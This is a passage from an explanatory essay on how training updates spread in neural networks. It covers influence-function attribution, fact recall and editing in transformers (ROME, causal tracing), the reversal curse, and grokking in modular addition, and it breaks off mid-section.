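Chance limits how high this score can be, because two models trained on the same subset still differ if they start from different weights or see the data in a different order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compare the variance from chance with the variance from the choice of subset. The ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles. If $\lambda$ is this ratio and the researchers average $R$ training runs per subset, chance divides the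 measured correlation by

$$\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$$

The image classifier's output depended more on chance than on which random subset of the images it had trained on. With five runs per subset, even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.77 on the image classifier and 0.96 on GPT-2, so some of the apparent failures of influence functions are due to noise in the test.

A simpler test is to remove the documents a method ranks highest, and influence functions generally pass it. When Ruis and colleagues removed influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight model and retrained it, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. They could not run this test on the pretraining data behind their main results.

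#### Surface form

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found evidence both for and against the objection about surface form. In one task, attribution methods had to find a few unsafe training examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The methods did much worse when the harmless data also included safe replies to harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. On a small Llama model, EK-FAC's score fell from 0.61 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

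In another task, the methods had to find the evidence for a fact. Keyword search often does best at this because the evidence and the question share words. Jiao and colleagues reduced this advantage by replacing names in the evidence, such as changing Microsoft to Google. On the same Llama model, keyword search then placed 24% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 49% for EK-FAC and 58% for a simpler comparison of gradients. The gradients therefore contain information about facts that shared wording doesn't explain, though no method was best at every task.

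In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on pretraining, using GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained pairs of models, one on the full data and one without the sentences that their filters identified as containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For facts and patterns that only the full-data model had learned, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

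The results for grammar varied widely. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind, but for reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% were. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

For facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both of the things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France. Among the top sentences for the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two and 19% mentioned both. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a document states the fact. The score is not necessarily wrong, since a model can learn which answers are likely from sentences that mention Paris but not France.

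#### Removing one document or all of them

An answer can depend entirely on a small group of training documents even when each document has a low influence score, because the documents may contain the same information. Suppose 50 documents state a fact and any one of them would be enough to teach it. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence score close to zero, but if all 50 were removed, the model would not learn the fact.

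Sindlinger and colleagues tested the effect of whole groups of sentences by training models on filtered text. For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both of the things the fact connects, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if it was fairly rare. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported, and the filtered model failed on 261 of these. It still answered the other 60% correctly, even though a fact counted only if the model chose the right answer in three different wordings, usually from dozens of candidates. The filters probably missed some sentences, but the result suggests that many factual answers also depend on indirect evidence from a wide range of documents.

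#### A few tokens in many documents

Influence functions also become less accurate when a fact appears in many documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-weight model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. When one document taught each fact, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, only 45% of those documents appeared in EK-FAC's top 50. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

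This happened because only a few tokens in each document contained the evidence, and averaging over the whole document hid their effect. The usual loss made this worse, because tokens that state a well-learned fact produce almost no gradient, like the well-fitted images in the MNIST classifier described earlier.

Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this weakness and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of their hardest tests, a simple gradient comparison went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. The new loss also helped in a retraining test on real facts. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 30% without the changes and by 46% with both. For TRAK, the new loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%.

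Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both used the usual loss and scored whole documents. This method could have overlooked documents that state a well-learned fact, so the figures of 55% and 30% for factual questions may be too low. Random errors in the scores also weaken correlations between questions, so the lack of overlap between factual questions is less certain than the overlap between slope questions.

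Whether a behaviour depends on a small part of the training data can also depend on whether one counts documents or tokens. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others on toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting general text. The document scores mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and of odd tokens in harmless text.

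Coalson and colleagues then corrected for influence on non-toxic text and selected about 2% of the tokens. Penalising the model for predicting these tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. A penalty is a stronger intervention than leaving text out, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the toxic behaviour depended on a small share of the tokens, scattered over many documents.

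## Is learning a fact a local change?

A language model can learn a new fact about one person without changing much of what it predicts about other people, but mainly when it can already recall facts of that kind. The information about the person can be local, but the model uses the same steps to turn a name and a question into an answer for many facts. In practice, however, ordinary training on one fact often changes the answers to similar questions about other subjects and often fails to change answers that follow logically from the fact.

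### From a name to an answer

Vaintrob's local example, completing "Barack" with "Obama", is an easier task than recalling where Obama was born. A model only has to recognise the last word and raise the probability of one token to complete the name, whereas recalling the birthplace requires it to identify the person, find information about him and select the part that answers the question. Evidence about factual recall therefore doesn't directly test Vaintrob's example, and completing the name may well be more local than recalling the birthplace.

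Most language models are transformers, which contain two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers for each token, called its representation. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed about 1,200 facts through each of two transformers, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Together with later work on names, their results suggest the following path for a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by":

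1. Attention combines the tokens of the name at its last token, "Music".
2. Early feedforward layers add many attributes of the subject to that token's representation.
3. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
4. Later attention layers use the relation to extract the right attribute, "Apple", from the subject's representation.

To test the second step, Geva and colleagues took the 50 words that the subject's representation most strongly suggested and measured what share were related to the subject. Switching off a run of early feedforward layers at that token cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%. To test the last step, they stopped the final token from receiving information from the subject. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

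Just before extraction, the correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the list of words derived from the subject's representation. The later layers therefore have to pick it out from everything else the model has retrieved about the subject, not just copy it.

An update that adds an attribute to one subject could therefore be local, while an update that changes how the model extracts owners could affect its answers about every company. But the layers' roles overlap. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) already linked the particular subject to the extracted attribute. Some heads contained hundreds of such links.

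### Feedforward layers as memories

Several years earlier, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had explained how a feedforward layer could store such information. Each neuron $i$ has a list of incoming weights, its key $k_i$, and a list of outgoing weights, its value $v_i$. Leaving out a constant, the layer's output is

$$y(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i,\qquad m_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot k_i)$$

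A neuron fires when the input matches its key and then adds its value to the output. The researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly. Human experts found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on text about television shows. A similar neuron that fired on "Barack" and raised the probability of "Obama" would be enough to produce Vaintrob's completion.

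The formula shows why a narrowly tuned key makes an update local. Suppose a small step on $x$ changes only the values, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The output on another input $x'$ then changes by

$$\Delta y(x')=-\eta\left(\sum_i m_i(x)\,m_i(x')\right)g$$

Only neurons that fire on both inputs contribute to the sum. If the only neuron that fires on "Barack" does not fire on other text, a step on "Barack" does not change the network's output on that text through this layer. For the same reason, sparse firing made updates much more local in the random ReLU networks of the second section.

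Real layers are less selective. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. If two unrelated inputs each activate a random 10%, about 41 of the 410 neurons active on one are also active on the other. If all active neurons fire equally strongly, a step on one input has a relative effect of 0.1 on the layer's output for the other, or 0.5 if each input activates half the neurons. The effect may be much smaller if a few strongly active neurons produce most of the output. But for at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every neuron in it, so the output usually combines many memories.

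Researchers still use this view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

If feedforward layers store facts, researchers should be able to find a fact and replace it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, attempted both. Their method for finding facts, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

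- The normal run gives the correct answer, "Seattle", and the researchers save all the internal activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, so the model usually loses the answer.
- The restoration run uses the same noise, but the researchers put one saved activation back and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the representation of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

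Meng and colleagues then edited single facts with a method called ROME, which treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a feedforward layer as a memory that converts a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. For a new fact, they take the subject's activations as the key $k_*$ and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. They then change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

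$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how often different directions occur among the keys for ordinary text. Multiplying the change by another key $k'$ gives the reach of the edit within that layer:

$$\Delta(Wk')=(v_*-Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

A plain gradient step on $W$ would have the same form without $C^{-1}$. Including $C^{-1}$ makes the update smaller along directions that many inputs share and larger along directions that few inputs share, as the inverse Hessian does in influence functions. Suppose 99% of keys are (1, 0), 1% are (0, 1) and the new fact has the key (1, 1). A plain step has a relative effect of 0.5 on both older keys, while the edit has a relative effect of 0.01 on the common key and 0.99 on the rare one.

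Meng and colleagues tested for side effects by teaching models false facts one at a time and checking the answers for neighbouring subjects, which originally had the same correct answer as the edited subject. If the edit moves Paris to another country, Marseille should stay in France. The table gives results for 2,000 edits to GPT-J. The first two columns show how often the new false answer was more likely than the true one, and the last shows how often the true answer remained more likely for neighbours.

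| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | True answer, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to most of the neighbours. Limiting the weight changes protected them, but the new fact then carried over to only about half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both tests. In one example, GPT-2 XL was edited to give medicine as the field of the physicist Pierre Curie. After the ROME edit, the model described Curie as a physician in several wordings and still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as before the edit. Two other editing methods made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist too.

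The damage from fine-tuning was probably concentrated on similar facts. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning lowered the score for neighbouring facts from 78.1% to 40.4%. On a separate benchmark of randomly chosen, unrelated facts, tested after each edit, accuracy fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The two drops are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks involve inserting different facts, and the second detects a change only if the model's top answer changes.

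ROME was a research tool for changing one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on the idea that ROME succeeds because causal tracing finds where models store facts. If that were right, editing a layer should work better for facts that tracing places in that layer. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts appeared to be in layers that ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit, yet the edits still worked.

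Across the layers Hase and colleagues tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. However, ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer, and little was left for tracing to predict. Still, they found the same lack of connection with other editing methods and measures of success.

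A plausible explanation is that an edit can work without altering the stored fact. Each layer adds to the representation, so a strong new signal for one city can outweigh the existing signal for another, wherever the model stores it. A successful edit shows that changing one layer can have local effects, but not that training stored the fact in that layer.

Later work also suggests that models may not all store facts in the same place. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feedforward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Qwen rely more on attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as additive, with several mechanisms contributing to the same answer.

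*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to understand the lookup itself. The researchers studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Using about 1,500 athletes, they narrowed the lookup down to five early feedforward layers, but did not fully explain how it works.

These layers have to solve a problem that bears directly on locality, which is that different people share parts of their names. Suppose the model represents a name as the sum of two unrelated vectors of equal length, one for "Michael" and one for "Jordan". If a linear layer learns from this sum that Michael Jordan plays basketball, it also moves half as far towards "basketball" for Michael Smith, because the two names share one of their two vectors. A neuron can avoid this by firing only when both parts are present:

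$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for the surname Jordan. The neuron outputs 0 for Michael Smith, so changes to its outgoing weights don't affect the network's output for that name.

Nanda and colleagues tested nine facts about Michael Jordan and found that a neuron's importance for one fact was usually a poor predictor of its importance for another. The model therefore does not use one neuron to recognise Jordan and supply every fact about him, because then the same neurons would matter for every fact. They also found a neuron that responded to baseball players and helped the model name their sport, but it fired on unrelated text too, such as "External" in the heading "External links".

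After six to seven person-months, they concluded that the lookup table was spread over several layers and might have no simpler structure. Knowing one athlete's sport gives little help in guessing another's, so training is unlikely to produce a tidy scheme. A fact can therefore be specific to one person even though the model stores it across many weights, each of which also helps store other facts. This is the distinction from the first section between changing few weights and affecting few inputs.

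### What facts have in common

Watching a model learn facts from scratch gives clearer evidence of what those facts share. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on each person using sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

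The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at a level no better than it could reach without information about any individual. It began to learn which attributes belonged to whom only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people, perhaps because the same person has to appear several times in training before there is evidence that their attributes are fixed.

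During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns it needed for recall. It attended more and more to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Until this attention pattern forms, backpropagation spreads the error over irrelevant words, so the feedforward layers receive a poor signal about which name the answer belongs to.

To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models but replaced their attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because at that stage the model was attending to the type of attribute and ignoring the name.

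The attention patterns also seem to carry over from some people to others. Training on a small group first and then on everyone left the model with more knowledge than training on everyone from the start. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, although too much imbalance caused overfitting. A step on one biography during the plateau is therefore partly diffuse, because it improves the attention patterns the model uses to recall facts about other people. Once those patterns have formed, most of what the model still has to learn is specific to each person.

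A different experiment separates the stored facts from the ability to use them. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as "mother" and "author". In the first phase, the models learned each pair of names with a meaningless symbol between them, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". In the second, they trained on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

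After 20 passes through the pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 36% of ordinary questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after one pass through the second phase, averaged over the five relations and ten wordings that were not in the training data.

| Facts per relation in the second phase | One training wording | Two wordings | Ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 88% | 89% |
| 50 | 76% | 93% | 91% |
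| 100 | 79% | 94% | 95% |

Adding paraphrases helped more than adding facts. Training on ten facts in two wordings gave better results than training on all 100 facts in one wording. With a single wording, the model may link the symbol to that sentence more than to the relation the sentence expresses.

In the most extreme test, after ten passes of rote learning, the second phase trained the model on one fact about an author, in one wording, for eight passes. The model could then answer every question about the memorised author facts in that wording, and 75% in new wordings. Training on one fact had thus changed its answers to questions about many other facts that it had already stored.

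The training changed the model's knowledge of the five relations in the experiment but preserved its older knowledge of unrelated relations. Questions about unrelated relations did not start to produce the memorised names. The second phase worked much better after thorough memorisation. With 50 author facts and one wording, accuracy on new wordings was 35% when the second phase followed three passes of rote learning and 98% when it followed ten.

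The symbol was essential, because models that had memorised only pairs of names, with no symbol between them, did not generalise. This fits the idea that the facts shared a route to the answer and the second phase connected ordinary questions to it. Wu and colleagues also found that the symbol's internal representation became more similar to those of questions with the same meaning, though this doesn't prove that the similarity caused the improvement.

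### New facts can damage old ones

Even when a model can already recall facts, storing new ones may not be a local change. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Introducing more new people at once made the collapse worse. Mixing the original biographies into the new training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

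The attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so the model probably still had its general mechanism for recall. A small feedforward network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour on a simpler task. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute most of the damage to the feedforward memories, where new key-value pairs corrupt existing ones.

Large early steps in fine-tuning may contribute to the collapse. As soon as the model knew facts about the people in its training data, it also began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. A confident mistake produces a large loss derivative, and the new name must already be activating stored memories to produce one. Fine-tuning then makes large changes to memories that the model also uses to recall facts about other people. Fine-tuning on some of the original people did not cause the collapse, as one would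 expect if the model already fitted their biographies well and took only small steps.

This experiment used a small model and thousands of similar biographies, which can interfere with one another because they involve the same kinds of answers. Learning one fact among varied text may do much less damage to a large model. But the priming described earlier shows that larger models are still affected, since a surprising new word can turn up in other contexts on the same theme.

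### New facts often fail to reach their consequences

An update can also be too local to be useful. The best-known case is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when a prompt then gave the description and asked for the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

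The key-value picture helps explain this failure. Training on the sentence can attach the film to a key that the model computes from the director's name. The reversed question begins with the film, which produces a different key, and the training has not attached the director to that key. ROME edits have the same limitation. Meng and colleagues note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

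The reversal curse depends on the training objective as well as on how models store facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that, on one reversal task, accuracy was about 80% for GLM, a language model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact when they reversed the word order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

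Rote learning helped a model answer reversed questions, but only modestly. Wu and colleagues had the model memorise facts about mothers, then trained it on the reversed question for some of those facts. Its accuracy on reversed questions about the remaining facts rose from 0% to 26%, compared with 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the original facts were in the prompt, the model answered every reversed question correctly.

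They also tested conclusions that require two facts, such as where someone's child studied. Accuracy was 14% both without rote learning of the family relationships and after 15 passes of it, but 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version, accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 passes, so the evidence that deeper memorisation helps with such conclusions is weak. With both facts in the prompt, the model reached 95%.

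Matelsky and colleagues saw a similar gap when a model could draw a conclusion from invented facts in its prompt but not after training on them. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, tried to close this gap by changing the weights from which an update starts. For a text $c$ and a question $q$, they looked for starting weights $\theta$ such that

$$P_{\theta-\eta\nabla L(c,\theta)}(\cdot\mid q)\;\approx\;P_{\theta_B}(\cdot\mid c,q)$$

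The left side is the model's answer after one gradient step on the text, and the right side is the original model's answer, with weights $\theta_B$, when the text is in its prompt. The training covered many texts and questions, and the tests then applied single steps to new texts.

With Llama 3.2 1B, this training substantially improved answers to reversed questions after one step, though they remained less accurate than answers to questions in the original order. Training on correct answers instead of the original model's answers gave very similar results. On questions about short passages, the version trained on correct answers raised accuracy after one step from 47.3% to 58.6%, compared with 87.7% when the passage was in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 72.0% when both the preparation and the step changed only a small set of added weights.

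How far a fact spreads therefore depends partly on what the model has learned before. Changing the starting weights by adding a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of change, to the model's weight matrices worked about as well as retraining all the weights. It gave an accuracy of 59.4% after one full gradient step on a passage.

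## How does a network learn a rule that covers all its inputs?

Small networks that learn arithmetic are the best-understood example. They often memorise their training questions first, and later replace most of what they memorised with a few features that all the questions share. After that, a training step on one question can change the answers to many others that look nothing like it. Facts about people rarely allow this, because they don't follow one rule as sums do, and knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's.

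### Generalisation long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the other half.

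The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step one million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and test equations tended to rise together. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the delay in 384 training set-ups on modular arithmetic. In the fitted formula, generalisation came about four times sooner when the data doubled, but only 1.2 times sooner when the network's width doubled.

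For some tables, Power and colleagues' networks never learned a rule. On $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### How a network adds modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830.

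The network treats numbers as angles on a circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past 112 brings the total back round to 0 automatically. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first layer converts each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times that counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle.
2. The attention and feedforward layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the total angle, $w_k(a+b)$. With $x$ and $y$ standing for the angles of the two numbers, they use identities such as

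$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\,\cos y-\sin x\,\sin y$$

3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and adds up the scores for several frequencies.

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers would score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

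Sums of these five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than guessing. When they removed all the other frequencies from its output, its loss fell by 70%.

Networks with different random starting weights learned other frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing the algorithm doesn't explain why training finds it, and tries to derive the waves from the training data and the largest terms in the gradient.

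### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they checked how much the network had used them at each stage of training. They measured the loss with only those five frequencies left in the output, which shows how well the rule works by itself, and the training loss with the five removed, which shows how well the network could do by memorisation alone. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch (a pass through the training data).

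| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Loss using only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore built the rule over thousands of steps while its test loss hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers. The rule and the memorised answer agree on a training pair, but on a new pair the memorising part of the network still adds high scores to some wrong answers, and the rule has to outweigh them.

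A simpler task shows how a gradual change in the weights can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 1s and 0s to classify whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. At first the network used all thirty digits to memorise the strings. Weight decay then gradually reduced the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits. Test accuracy jumped when the last of these weights were close to zero.

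### What one step changes before and after the rule

As a hypothetical example, suppose that plain gradient descent trains only a network's output layer and takes one step on the pair 3 + 4.

If the network is a lookup table with separate weights for every pair, the step changes one entry out of 12,769. If its features depend only on the sum, it cannot tell 3 + 4 from 0 + 7 or 50 + 70, so the step changes all 113 pairs that add up to 7 by the same amount. On a pair whose sum differs by $d$, the change relative to the change on 3 + 4 is

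$$\frac1n\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kd}{113}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of frequencies. This is the tangent kernel for the two pairs, divided by its value for 3 + 4 with itself.

| Features | Relative change on the 112 other pairs with the same sum | Relative change on the 12,656 pairs with other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 |
| All 56 frequencies of the sum | 1 | −0.009 |
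| The five frequencies above | 1 | Between −0.75 and 0.52 |

With all 56 frequencies, the update changes the 112 other pairs with the same sum as much as it changes 3 + 4, and it hardly changes pairs with other sums. The update is therefore local if we compare pairs by their sums. It is diffuse if we compare them by the numbers they contain, because only one of the 112 pairs, 4 + 3, contains a 3 or a 4.

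With only five frequencies, the update is much less local even by that measure. The typical change on other sums is about 0.30, and 82% of all pairs change at least a tenth as much as 3 + 4 does.

These side effects don't have to cause wrong answers. If the output weights start at zero and the network takes one step on a batch containing one pair for each of the 113 sums, the side effects add up to exactly the scores in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. The right answer scores highest on all 12,769 pairs, and the next-highest answer scores about half as much. If the network already had the features, 113 examples would be enough to learn the whole table, so most of the difficulty lies in learning the features.

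The sum is a fairer way to compare pairs than their features because it does not depend on the network. Comparing pairs by their features would be circular, as in the first section, because here the relative change equals the cosine similarity between the two pairs' features.

Real training also changes the earlier layers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a training step on 3 + 4 changes how the network represents 3 and 4, at least one of which appears in 448 of the pairs. So even while it is memorising, such a network isn't a perfect lookup table.

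The clusters a network learns can also be hard to predict. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer multiplies modulo a prime by turning multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. In this ordering the neighbours of 6 are 2 and 4, so a researcher who expected an update to spread to the next number up would check the wrong numbers.

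### Why memorisation comes first

At the start of training, the numbers are unrelated symbols and the weights are random, so nothing in the network reflects the fact that 3 + 4 and 0 + 7 have the same sum. Apart from chance, the effect of a training step for one pair on another pair can therefore depend only on which symbols the two pairs share, and these two share none.

*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) develops a related idea into a theory. Early in training, the tangent kernel stays roughly constant, so the network behaves like a regression with fixed features. The paper proves that such a network can fit the training pairs but still do badly on new ones. To generalise, it has to learn new features, which changes the kernel.

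Memorised answers are also easier to learn than a general rule. In the published conversation *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry (Vaintrob) suggest that memorising one example takes effectively one weight, while a general circuit needs many weights to work together. A half-built circuit does little to lower the loss, so at first the gradient hardly strengthens it.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this slow start in a small simulation. Each circuit's strength is the product of two weights, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. The general circuit starts with much smaller weights and becomes significant only around step 2,500, long after the memorising circuit. When both circuits learn at the same speed, test loss falls together with training loss and there is no grokking. The simulation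 shows that a slow start is enough to cause the delay, but the paper leaves open why general circuits in real networks develop slowly.

### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

It is not obvious why further training should change a network whose memorising circuit already answers every training question correctly. Pope (2022) raised this question in the forum post *Hypothesis*, soon after the discovery of grokking.

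A network can still become more confident in answers it already gets right. The usual loss falls a little when the probability of the right answer rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it never reaches zero. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, argued that the memorising circuit can't have reached near-certainty on every example, or the gradients would have vanished. Many examples can reinforce a shared feature, but only one reinforces each memorised answer.

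Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% on all 3,830 training pairs. Each pair then has a loss derivative of about 0.001 in magnitude. A memorised answer receives a push of 0.001 from its own pair, but a feature that helps on every pair could receive a total push of up to 3.8. Pope argued that this is why gradient descent itself tends to replace narrow circuits with general ones.

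#### The efficiency argument

Weight decay gives the network another reason to change. It adds a cost for large weights, so training reduces the total

$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual loss, $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it gives right answers high scores with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, the network can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

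Memorising takes more squared weight with each added example, while a rule takes the same amount however many examples it covers. Suppose that reaching a given score takes one unit of squared weight for each memorised example and 1,000 units for the whole rule. With 500 examples, memorising takes less squared weight than the rule, but with 3,830 it takes more. Varma and colleagues call the point at which the two amounts are equal, here 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. It should not depend on $\alpha$, which multiplies both amounts.

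They tested four predictions on addition modulo 113, two of them about the same experiment:

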